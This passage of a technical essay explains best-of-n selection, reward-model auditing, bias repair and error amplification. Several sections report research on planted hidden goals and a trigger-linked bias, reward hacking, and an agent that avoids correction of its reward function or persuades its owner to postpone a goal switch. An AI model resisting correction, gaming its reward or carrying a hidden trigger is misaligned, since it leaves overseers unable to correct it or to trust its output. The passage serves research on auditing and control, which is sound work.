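The explicit models were about 11 percentage points more accurate on new chat examples but about 10 points less accurate on mathematics and code, so putting preferences in a separate scorer doesn't make them generalise better everywhere. It also doesn't make them easier to read.

With enough access, an auditor can query both an explicit reward model and the implicit reward of a generator trained with DPO. If she has the generator and its earlier version, she can calculate the implicit reward of any text, much as she would score it with a reward model. But an explicit score is less sensitive to wording, so a test on one phrasing is a better guide to other phrasings. A best-of-n system also uses the explicit score to choose its reply. A generator trained with DPO never calculates its implicit reward when it writes, so the auditor still has to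 find out how the preferences affect its replies.

The advantage is clearest when she suspects a particular bias. To check whether a reward model favours chocolate, she can add chocolate to a recipe and compare the two scores. With a generator, she would have to collect many recipes and judge whether chocolate appears too often, or calculate probabilities under the model. Thinking to check for chocolate is hard in both cases. For example, Wang and colleagues found a bias towards redundant spacing in a leading public reward model that anyone could query.

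The success rates for planted goals probably make goals in the weights look easier to find than they are. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces they found come from overfitting to narrow data, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them. Diff Mining was less affected and still found relevant tokens when two thirds of the data was ordinary text. But a goal that develops over a model's entire training may have no single subject for such a method to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues give a similar warning about their own models.

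A planted goal can also be harder to find, because researchers often train the model to hide it. A tendency that arises by accident may show in ordinary replies, as flattery did in AuditBench, where the agent reliably found it through chat. But researchers looking for a planted goal know when the search is over, whereas an auditor who finds one unplanned goal can't tell whether there are others.

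None of these studies planted the same objective in a scorer and in a generator and had the same auditors search for both, so the size of the advantage is a matter of judgement. It is probably large for checking a suspected flaw and much smaller for discovering an unsuspected one. An auditor of a best-of-n system also has to examine both the scorer and the generator, because the generator's tendencies influence which replies reach the scorer.

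## Replacing or repairing the scorer

An operator who learns that a scorer has a serious error can install a different scorer or repair the existing one. Neither changes the generator's weights, but both take more work than editing a line of configuration.

### Installing a different scorer

Plain best-of-n works with a new scorer immediately, since only the order of the scores matters. If a system also compares scores with a fixed threshold, that threshold may need to change because the new scorer may use a different scale. Suppose the shop sends the winning reply only if it scores above 1.5 on the customers' reward model, and otherwise passes the question to staff. On the policy scorer's scale, three of the four replies about the lamp would score above 1.5, including "Please contact customer services." To set a new threshold, the shop could score a few hundred past replies with the policy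 scorer and have staff mark the ones they would have sent.

A threshold may not carry over between two reward models either. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores can differ from prompt to prompt. Even with a single reward model, a threshold of 1.5 could therefore be strict for questions about returns and lenient for questions about delivery.

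The operator also has to reconsider the number of samples. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that if scores never tie, the reply chosen by best-of-n gets a higher score than a single ordinary reply with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). The KL divergence from the generator's original distribution is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For 16 samples, these come to 94% and 1.84 nats, whichever scorer the system uses. Even a useless scorer would reach 94%, because the same scorer both chooses the reply and judges the comparison. To find out how many samples work well with a new scorer, the operator needs people or some other independent check to rate the chosen replies at several values of *n*.

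Lamparth and colleagues recommend a similar test for anyone who edits a reward model. The developer uses the edited model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two generators from different families, then measures the correctness, length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) of the resulting replies. The same test would suit an entirely new scorer.

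### Costs compared with retraining

If the objective is in the generator's weights, developers need a new training run to test each change. Lamparth and colleagues compared three settings of a penalty on long replies by training a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it four times per setting to allow for random variation, for a total of 12 runs of 600 steps each. In a best-of-n system, developers could generate one set of candidates, store their scores and lengths, and compare all three settings by subtracting each length penalty from the stored scores. Malik and colleagues saved work in the same way when they ranked one set of replies with many reward models.

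Training also needs more recalibration than best-of-n, because developers have to set β, the strength of RLHF's KL penalty. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank all replies identically can still produce different generators, although best-of-n would choose the same replies with either model.

However, best-of-n uses more compute per request. For a summarisation task, Gui and colleagues sampled up to eight summaries for each of 14,764 prompts, or up to about 118,000 in total, to train a generator that needs only one sample per request. A best-of-8 system generates seven extra summaries per request, so it would produce that many extra summaries after about 17,000 requests. This comparison leaves out the compute for the training itself and for running the scorer. Still, a busy product could pass the break-even point quickly, while a developer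 who often changes the objective would have to retrain the generator each time.

### Subtracting a bias from a reward model

Editing a line of code can't fix a reward model's biases, so Fein and colleagues looked for a way to remove them from five reward models without retraining. Four were recent models from the Skywork and AllenAI projects, and the fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa.

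Their method looks for a direction in the reward model's hidden representation that corresponds to the bias. For expressed uncertainty, they used pairs of answers that differed only in their opening, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12" and "The answer is 12." They averaged the representations of the hedged answers, subtracted the average for the direct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p*. For each new reply, they change the representation *h* to

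*h*′ = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*

Here *p* · *h* measures how far the representation extends along *p*, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, the correction removes the entire component along *p*. If a hedged reply's representation extends 4 units along *p* and the scoring layer deducts half a point per unit, the full correction raises the reply's score by 2 points. An operator can undo the repair by setting α to 0.

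| Bias | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The DeBERTa model favoured long answers; several newer models penalised them, even when they were correct | Clearly reduced |
| Expressed uncertainty | All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer | Reduced in all five |
| Position in a list | An option's chance of winning varied by 2 to 28% with its place in the list | Reduced in three |
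| Agreement with the user | All five often preferred a wrong answer that the user had suggested | No reduction without side effects |
| Style of particular language models | Scores correlated weakly with how typical a reply was of a given model | Fein and colleagues consider a simple correction unworkable |

Developers of the newer reward models had selected training data so that the models would not favour long replies. Fein and colleagues tested these models on mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer of ordinary length and a correct answer padded to an average of 477 words. The models were less accurate when the correct answer was padded, which suggests that their developers had overcorrected for length.

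The correction also worked when the reward models chose from 64 candidates. On mathematics questions, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the bias had apparently not reduced accuracy much there.

The best correction strength, α, varies between reward models, so a setting that improves one can make another worse. In a second test of uncertainty, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers. They measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favoured and whether that model could identify the correct answer. For one Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to almost zero at α = 1.5. For another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1.

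Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user in 24 to 63% of cases. The correction could not reduce this without side effects, such as making the models agree less with users who were right. The researchers concluded that the models represent agreement along the same direction as information they need for good judgments, so subtracting that direction removes both.

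To check for wider damage, they ran the corrected models on RewardBench 2. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction, the position correction, or all the corrections combined, and did not change after the uncertainty correction. The statistical test only ruled out a loss of 5 percentage points or more, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The measured loss of 0.8 points is better evidence that the damage was small. Reward models are therefore fairly close to being correctable for length and uncertainty, but not for sycophancy.

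### Repairs that create another bias

RewardBench 2 tests a reward model on a fixed collection of replies, but a system in use selects or learns new ones. Lamparth and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the correction, studied what the benchmark can miss as a result.

In a training experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the strongest length penalty shortened replies from an average of 204 tokens to 170. The generator's accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on factual questions without answer options fell from 56% to 41%. The penalty caused both changes, since training without it had left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and which reward models already tend to score lower. They use the term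 "reward bias substitution" for cases like this, where removing one bias increases the optimization pressure on another.

A fixed penalty per token is cruder than subtracting a direction, and training can change a generator more than selection does. Lamparth and colleagues therefore also tested two published repairs for length bias under best-of-n. One, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how scores depend on length across all prompts and subtracts the effect. It reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled replies to different prompts. However, best-of-n compares only replies to the same prompt. In those comparisons, the four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter replies, and three had a larger bias than before. One model's best-of-n accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.6 percentage points.

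The correction by Fein and colleagues did better. It still improved the selected replies for four of the five reward models, but quality fell in at least one setting.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no benchmark with a fixed set of replies can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality, even if every reply's true quality is known. In a simplified mathematical setting, they construct four generators that give four different outcomes with the same reward model, repair and benchmark results. An operator therefore has to test a repair with the generator it will be used with, and test it again after updating that generator. Even then, the test covers only the features the operator measures. None of 30 published works on repairing biases reported enough to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted.

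### When a system has reason to resist

A system that plans ahead might act to prevent someone from replacing its scorer. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses agents that simulate possible futures and rate those futures with their current reward function, a design it calls current-RF optimisation. Whether such an agent has reason to resist a change to its reward function depends on whether its planning accounts for the new function steering its later actions.

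Their example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The function is corrected if the agent visits the user's square, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain other squares.

An agent that takes future changes into account predicts that a correction would make it collect diamonds. Its current function favours rocks, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores future changes plans as if its current function were permanent, so it has no reason to avoid the user. In the example, it gets corrected and collects diamonds. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximises whatever reward it will actually receive, changes the function to reward both objects and collects both.

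The result for the second agent assumes that the reward function does not directly affect the world and that its ratings depend only on the state of the world. If other agents could read the function, for instance, the agent might want to change it to appear more cooperative. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function also has no reason to protect it from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the designs depends on whether this protection matters more than letting the user make changes.

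They also describe agents that treat a user's corrections as evidence of what the user wants. Such an agent can plan for corrections and may seek them out. But it can ignore a valid correction if its designers gave it a poor model of how corrections relate to the user's wishes.

A single best-of-n call rates finished replies and does not forecast later calls, so the selection rule gives the system no reason to protect its scorer. A scorer that rates long-term plans can create such a reason. Suppose the shop's agent chooses plans by their estimated effect on next year's sales, and the owner intends to switch it to customer satisfaction on Monday. If the estimate accounts for the switch, adding a step to persuade the owner to postpone it may raise a plan's score. If the estimate is based on the agent pursuing sales all year, postponing the switch does not raise the score. When ordinary code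 makes the forecast, developers can read the code to see which assumption it uses. When a language model makes it, they have to test whether mentioning the switch in the prompt changes the scores.

### When selected replies become training data

Sampling several replies to every prompt takes extra compute, which gives developers a reason to train the generator on the replies that a scorer selected. BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, draws several replies to each training prompt and keeps the best and the worst. Training raises the probability of the best reply and moves the ratio of the two replies' probabilities towards the value that best-of-n would produce. In one comparison, the trained generator's single replies beat the original generator's about 85% of the time, close to the 89% expected from best-of-8. Gui and colleagues list several earlier projects that trained on best-of-n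 samples, including work by Touvron and colleagues at Meta.

Gui and colleagues did not test what happens if developers replace the scorer afterwards, but their formula for the best-of-n distribution suggests an answer. If a fraction *Q* of the original generator's replies score lower than a given reply, best-of-n multiplies that reply's probability by

*nQ*ⁿ⁻¹

With eight samples, a reply at the top of the scorer's ranking becomes eight times as likely. A reply in the middle, where *Q* is 0.5, becomes 16 times less likely, and one that ranks above only a fifth of the others becomes almost 10,000 times less likely. A generator that imitates this distribution perfectly has the old scorer's preferences in its weights. If a new scorer favours the middling replies, the generator would need about 16 times as many samples to produce one, and with no scorer its replies would still reflect the old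 preferences.

Errors in the scorer can pass into the weights in the same way, and the developers may not notice. Gui and colleagues used the OpenAssistant DeBERTa model both to choose the training replies and to judge the results, so their evaluation could not show whether the generator had learned the model's errors. Fein and colleagues later found that this model did no better than chance at telling correct from incorrect mathematics answers of ordinary length. Developers who kept the weights from before this training can remove the old objective by going back to them, but they lose any later improvements.

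### When someone else replaces the scorer

If an operator can easily replace an objective, so can anyone else who gains control of the scaffold. Yum (2024) raises this objection to language agents, whose goals are sentences in a file, in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*. He argues that if such agents are easier to align with people's intentions, they are also easier to align with harmful ones, and that criminals, terrorists and hostile states have strong incentives to use them. Readable plans may also help these users, since an organisation worried about an AI system making mistakes while designing a bioweapon might be more willing to proceed if it could read the system's plans.

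Yum thinks the harm probably outweighs the benefit. Some harms are irreversible, and malicious users don't wait for the testing and approval that slow down beneficial uses. He doubts that developers can restrict access to trustworthy people, since software gets stolen and people can pretend to be responsible. He also expects users to find ways around built-in refusals.

In reply, Kirk-Giannini accepts that there may be a trade-off between preventing misuse and preventing loss of control. But he argues that Yum needs to compare a world that adopts an alignment strategy with one where AI advances at the same rate without it. Many of the harms on Yum's list, such as wider surveillance, depend on technical advances that will probably happen in both worlds. The list also leaves out a catastrophe caused by an AI system that nobody controls, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini designed their proposal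 to make less likely. Yum would have to show that easier control adds more expected harm from misuse than it removes from loss of control.

Yum argues that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, citing, for example, software that mistranslates a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that these systems are simple, whereas the concern is about advanced ones that competently pursue unintended goals. His reply shows that Yum's case is incomplete, but it does not settle which risk is larger, because neither philosopher estimates both.

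The danger of a separate scorer also depends on who runs the scaffold. When a company hosts the system, its customers can send prompts but cannot edit the configuration, so a malicious user would have to break in or recruit an employee to change the scorer. When the company publishes the weights and code, anyone can delete a scorer that blocks dangerous replies. That is easier than getting past refusals trained into the weights, which takes further training or a successful jailbreak.

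## What the generator adds to the effective objective

As the lamp example showed, a scorer can only choose among the replies the generator writes. The generator also affects which qualities occur together in a reply, so a scorer that selects for one quality also selects for the others that come with it, even if they don't add to the score.

### A generator term and a score term

Developers usually want a scorer to improve the generator's replies without changing them beyond recognition. One way to state this aim is to look for the distribution with the highest average score within a fixed KL divergence of the generator's original distribution. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that only one distribution achieves it:

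π\*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) · exp(λ*r*(*y*))

Here π_ref(*y*) is the probability that the original generator writes reply *y*, *r*(*y*) is the reply's score, and λ sets how much the scores count. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so a constant scales the right-hand side to make the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln π\*(*y*) = ln π_ref(*y*) + λ*r*(*y*) − constant

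The effective objective therefore has a generator term, ln π_ref(*y*), and a score term, λ*r*(*y*). Someone who reads the scorer learns only about the score term.

In the lamp example, the customers' reward model scored the false promise 2.3 and the reply about the guarantee 1.7. If λ is 1, this difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of the promise over the guarantee reply by e^0.6, or about 1.8. If the generator writes the guarantee reply three times as often as the promise, the guarantee reply is still more likely. If λ is 5, the multiplier is about 20 and the promise becomes more likely. A reply that the generator never writes has a probability of zero at any value of λ.

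Best-of-n approximates this distribution. Yang and colleagues proved this for long replies, assuming that tokens are independent of each other and that a reply's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the proof to generators whose next token depends on earlier ones, though the score must still be a sum over neighbouring parts of the reply. Both proofs require the number of samples to grow exponentially with the reply's length.

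The match can be poor with few samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible outputs in which best-of-n achieves a clearly worse trade-off than the formula until *n* reaches about 50. The paper's alternative picks one of the *n* candidates at random, favoring higher-scoring ones, and gets closer to the formula as *n* grows.

Best-of-n makes no reply more than *n* times as likely as before, according to the exact formula from Gui and colleagues. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) approximates best-of-n with the two-term formula, but replaces a reply's score with its win rate against the generator's other replies. The score term then depends on the generator too, because a reply that beats nearly everything a weak generator writes may be only average for a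 strong one.

### When acceptable replies are rare

Suppose a fraction *p* of the generator's replies to a prompt are acceptable, and the scorer never makes a mistake. All *n* candidates are unacceptable with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the candidates include an acceptable one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 16, the probability of drawing at least one acceptable reply is 1.6%. In the other 98.4% of calls, the system has nothing acceptable to return, and an auditor who read the scorer would find no flaw in it and get no warning of this. Drawing 100 replies raises the probability to 9.5%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. Theoretical work treats this as a matter of coverage, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes as the generator placing enough probability on high-reward replies.

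Much of a system's failure can come from the generator. Chow and colleagues gave Gemma 2B, a small model, 32 attempts at each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for 60.0% of the problems, but when a learned verifier chose among the attempts, the system answered only 26.8% correctly. A perfect verifier could therefore have raised accuracy by about 33 percentage points. No verifier could have helped with the remaining 40% of problems, because every attempt was wrong.

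The generator still affects which reply the system returns when many candidates pass. In Chow and colleagues' formula for a verifier that returns only pass or fail, the system returns passing replies in the same proportions as the generator produces them. Suppose a test suite checks that a login program accepts the right passwords, and nine out of ten of the generator's passing programs store those passwords unencrypted. Nine out of ten of the passing programs that the system returns will also store them unencrypted. The tests may be correct and easy to read, but reading them would not reveal this tendency.

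### A generator whose better replies carry a bias

*Alignment Tampering* describes a generator deliberately built so that quality and an unwanted feature occur together. GPT-4.1-mini wrote two kinds of reply to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning AI, whatever the topic. The other was unhelpful, told the user to do harmful things, and did not mention AI. Qwen2.5-7B was then fine-tuned to produce both kinds about equally often when a prompt contained the words "can you", and mostly replies without "AI" otherwise.

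The resulting generator mentioned AI in 42.4% of replies to prompts containing "can you" and 11.8% of replies to other prompts. When GPT-4.1 ranked sets of four replies from best to worst, the biased replies had an average rank of 1.73 and the unbiased ones 2.59.

To train a reward model, the researchers paired the best and worst reply from each set. When GPT-4.1 judged the replies, only the preferred reply mentioned AI in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. With human raters, the figures were similar, at 36.1% and 1.3%. GPT-4.1 was not favouring the word itself, since it chose the version without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two replies were otherwise similar. But the comparisons recorded only which reply was better, not why, and the reward model learned to favour the word. In new pairs with similar content, it scored the reply with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time.

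With this reward model as the scorer, the share of selected replies that mentioned AI rose from 20% at *n* = 1 to 60% at *n* = 16. Training the generator with PPO or DPO instead raised it to nearly 100%. The researchers also repeated the best-of-n experiment with a Llama model and with a Qwen model that had learned to mix the two kinds of reply for all prompts.

| Replies drawn per prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
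|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bias tied to "can you" | 24.4% | 38.6% | 55.4% | 66.4% | 78.2% |
| Qwen, bias on all prompts | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Chance of at least one biased candidate if each has a 45.4% chance | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row uses the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ to give the highest rate of biased replies that selection could reach if every prompt had the same 45.4% rate. The Qwen results come fairly close to it because the scorer picked a biased reply nearly every time one was available.

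The quality of the selected replies rose along with the bias. A developer who checked only whether people preferred the new replies would have thought the system was successful. The same method also amplified nine other planted biases, including promotion of Tesla, claims that women are superior to men, and the model's arguments against being switched off.

### Reward models that penalised the bias

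Using a reward model trained on other data may not avoid the problem. The four public reward models mentioned earlier, which penalised the word "AI" in matched pairs, all increased the bias as *n* grew.

| Reward model | Matched pairs in which the reply with "AI" scored higher | Average effect of "AI" on the score in matched pairs | Average lead of biased over unbiased replies during best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
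| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.1 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

The models use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. Skywork-Reward deducted about 4.5 points for mentioning AI, but the generator's biased replies were so much better in other ways that they still scored 31 points higher on average.

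A penalty large enough to outweigh the difference in quality would make the system choose the unhelpful and harmful replies, because this generator rarely writes a good reply without the word. The developer would have to change the generator instead.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers made the biased replies only slightly better than the others, and the bias rate still rose from 11.0% at *n* = 1 to 33.2% at *n* = 16. In the other, both kinds of reply were similar in quality, and the bias rate did not rise. Both experiments used reward models trained on the generators' own replies, as in the main experiment.

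A biased generator can also pass its bias to other models through reward models trained on its replies. The researchers trained reward models on comparisons of the biased generator's replies, then used them to train two ordinary models with PPO. The share of replies that mentioned AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. In a separate test, they mixed such comparisons into ordinary preference data, and a 5% share was enough to produce about as much amplification under best-of-n as the original data. An operator who replaces a biased generator but keeps a scorer trained on its output may therefore keep some of the bias.

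### Attempts to remove or detect it

The researchers tried three kinds of reward model that other teams had designed to ignore irrelevant features. InfoRM is designed to discard information that does not help predict preferences. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds training pairs in which the losing reply comes from a different prompt. Under best-of-n, all three increased bias and quality almost identically. In PPO training, the bias rate reached 100% with WARM. It reached only 59% with InfoRM and 67% with RRM, but their generators beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for WARM.

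Retraining the reward model on new comparisons from the trained generator eventually worked better against the bias. By the fifth round, most comparisons were between two biased replies, so the word no longer predicted which reply people preferred, and the bias rate rose much more slowly. But quality also improved more slowly than in earlier rounds.

The researchers also built a detector. It draws 512 replies to a prompt and tests whether they fall into two distinct groups, one with higher scores than the other. Out of 200 prompts, it flagged 50 for the biased generator and 2 for an ordinary one, and the most common two-word phrase in the 50 prompts was "can you". But 56% of the flagged prompts did not contain the phrase, and the detector missed 44% of the prompts that did. The false positives probably arose because a reward model can also separate unbiased replies into good and bad ones.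 The detector may be even less useful for a weaker association, because the replies might not form two groups.

All of this evidence comes from generators that the researchers engineered, and they say it is an open question whether the problem arises in ordinary training. Their two ordinary models did not show it for this word. As *n* rose from 4 to 16, the share of selected replies that mentioned AI fell slightly, from 15.6% to 13.4% in one model and from 17.6% to 14.8% in the other. Still, the problem can arise without the generator intending it, as long as reply quality is associated with some other feature, and the experiment with slightly better replies suggests that the association need not be strong. A developer who suspects a particular feature can compare how often it appears in single replies and in selected ones. This tests the generator and scorer together, which neither matched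 pairs nor reading the scorer can do.

### Training a generator for selection

Developers usually train a generator to write one good reply. If a scaffold will choose among several replies, a generator that writes varied ones may do better, because the scaffold can pick one excellent reply and discard the poor ones. Some researchers therefore train the generator to account for the later selection.

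*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the reward. For each training prompt, it draws 100 replies from the original generator and replaces a new reply's score with *C*, the fraction of those 100 that the new reply beats. For best-of-4, it then uses exp(10*C*) as the reward in ordinary RLHF. A reply that beats all 100 gets a reward about 148 times as large as one that beats half of them, so training concentrates on producing replies at the top of the scorer's ranking. With four samples, the resulting generators had win rates up to 3% higher than the best earlier method on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation, measured with a larger reward model that was not used in training.

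This gives the scorer's errors a second way to affect the output. Suppose one reply in 1,000 exploits a scorer error that ranks it first. Best-of-16 with the original generator returns such a reply in 1.6% of calls, close to the maximum 16-fold increase from selection alone. If training on the same scorer makes these replies 20 times as common, 2% of candidates contain the exploit, and best-of-16 returns one in about 28% of calls.

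RLHF's KL penalty limits how far training can go in this direction, and Balashankar and colleagues report that replacing raw scores with *C* reduces exploitation of reward model errors. But *C* keeps the scorer's ranking, so a bad reply at the top of that ranking still earns the highest reward.

Chow and colleagues use a different training signal. In one of their methods, the generator writes 32 answers, the verifier picks one, and training rewards the generator only if that answer is correct. When the verifier picks a wrong answer, the generator gets no reward, so it can learn to stop writing answers of that kind. The verifier's errors still shape the candidates, but training pushes the generator away from them. On MATH, the method raised Gemma 2B's best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. A generator trained on the verifier's scores alone performed poorly, which Chow and colleagues attribute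 to reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward.

The method needs a reliable check of correctness during training, which is available for mathematics problems with known answers but not for most questions to a shop's assistant. It also adapts the generator to one verifier. The training barely changed how often the 32 attempts included a correct answer, so most of the gain seems to have come from candidates that this verifier could judge more accurately. Other versions, trained with the known answers instead of the verifier, raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt from 60.0% to as much as 67.0%. But they gained much less when the learned verifier made the final choice, and Chow and colleagues call it critical to train with the verifier the system will later use. An operator who replaces that verifier may therefore lose much of the improvement until someone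 retrains the generator.

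## How selection amplifies the scorer's errors

A scorer can distort selection even if its errors are purely random and average zero over everything the generator writes. The scores of the selected replies will still be too high on average, because a reply is more likely to rank first if its score is too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to best-of-n.

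### The winner's curse in numbers

Let a reply's score be *s* = *q* + *e*, where *q* is its true quality and *e* is the scorer's error. Suppose *q* and *e* are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the highest-scoring of 16 replies has an average score of 1.41 × 1.77, or 2.50.

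Quality and error vary equally in this example, so on average half of any score is quality and half is error. The winner's true quality therefore averages 1.25, half its average score. A reply of that quality is still better than 89% of the generator's replies, but an error-free scorer would have picked replies with an average quality of 1.77.

Larger scoring errors raise the winning reply's average score but lower its average quality. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, the winner's average score would be 5.58 and its average quality 0.56. An operator who compared two scorers by the scores of their winning replies would therefore choose the noisier one.

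In this model, drawing more replies always raises the winner's average quality, even as the overestimate grows. With 1,000 samples, the winner's average score is 4.58 and its average quality is 2.29. The winner's curse alone therefore does not cause over-optimisation. For quality to fall, the errors must behave differently from how this model assumes.

### When a very high score is mostly error

A normal distribution makes extreme values very rare, so a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5 than from a quality of 0 and an error of 10. Extreme values are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, and a single huge error becomes the more likely explanation.

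For example, suppose that quality is still standard normal but the errors follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. A reply that scores 4 then has an expected quality of about 0.97. At a score of 10 the expected quality is 0.41, and at 30 it is only 0.13. So as *n* grows and the winning score rises, the winner's expected quality falls back towards that of an average reply.

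Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out how the quality of the highest-scoring sample depends on the distribution of the scorer's errors, assuming that the errors are independent of quality and that quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, the selected sample's quality approaches that limit as the number of samples, *n*, grows. With errors from the Laplace distribution, whose tails are somewhat heavier, it levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the generator's average. In simulations with up to 512 samples, quality eventually fell for all of the heaviest-tailed errors, however closely scores and quality were correlated, though a closer correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller.

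Even normally distributed errors can make selection lower quality if their size depends on how good the reply is. Suppose a reward model scores good replies consistently and bad ones erratically. With enough samples, the top score will nearly always belong to a bad reply that the model scored far too high. In one set of simulations, this made best-of-n worse than picking a reply at random. Quality also fell in a case where the scorer ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, so good accuracy on ordinary pairs does not rule out the problem.

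Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty that developers use in RLHF. Suppose the share of replies scoring above *t* is 1/*t*³, and that the highest scores are almost entirely error. A trained generator could behave as before 99.9% of the time and otherwise give replies that score above 10,000. Its average score would rise by about 15 points with no gain in quality, and its KL divergence from the original generator would be less than 0.03 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warned that future sources of reward might not.

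### How far best-of-n can move the output

The pressure that best-of-n puts on a scorer has a limit that does not depend on the scorer. Recall that best-of-n multiplies a reply's probability by *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, where *u* is the fraction of the generator's replies that score lower. The factor *u*ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other *n* − 1 candidates all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of ln(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) over the selected replies:

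KL = ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of ln *u*) = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The last step holds because ln *u* averages −1/*n* over the selected replies. Tied scores reduce the divergence, so the formula gives a maximum.

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when a rare kind of output becomes much more common. A second bound limits this increase for any class of outputs, such as replies that exploit a particular flaw. Suppose each candidate has probability *p* of belonging to the class. Best-of-n can return a member of the class only if at least one of the *n* candidates belongs to it, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the *n* separate probabilities, which is *np*. Selection therefore makes the class at most *n* times as common, even if the scorer gives every member the highest possible score.

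| Samples | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Maximum KL divergence | Maximum increase for any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 nats | 1× |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.64 nats | 4× |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.84 nats | 16× |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.62 nats | 100× |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.91 nats | 1,000× |

The second and third columns assume the normal distributions described above, but the last two hold for any scorer.

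The proof requires every candidate to come from the original generator. AlphaEvolve and similar systems break this condition because they put high-scoring outputs into the prompt for the next round. Suppose an exploit takes ten small changes, each of which appears in 10% of new versions and raises the score. Ten random changes in a row would produce it once in 10 billion attempts. If the system instead draws 16 versions per round and builds on the best one, each round has an 81% chance of including the next change. A run of ten rounds uses 160 candidates and has a 13% chance of producing the full exploit. The bound still holds for each round, but the factors of 16 multiply, so ten rounds can raise the probability of a chain by up to 16¹⁰, or about a trillion. This helps explain why AlphaEvolve found so many gaps in its evaluators.

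Reinforcement learning has the same property, since each update changes the generator that writes the next replies. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples to reach a divergence of 10 nats from the original generator, and over a billion to reach 20. Training has no comparable limit. If it makes a generator always give one particular 200-token reply, and the original generator would have chosen each of those tokens 60% of the time, the divergence is about 102 nats, which no feasible number of samples could match.

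Best-of-n still optimizes the score strongly, despite its smaller divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares it with PPO and a similar algorithm, GRPO, and finds that best-of-n comes close to the highest score theoretically possible for a given KL divergence. If the scorer is wrong about the top replies, best-of-n is therefore also efficient at finding those errors.

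### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

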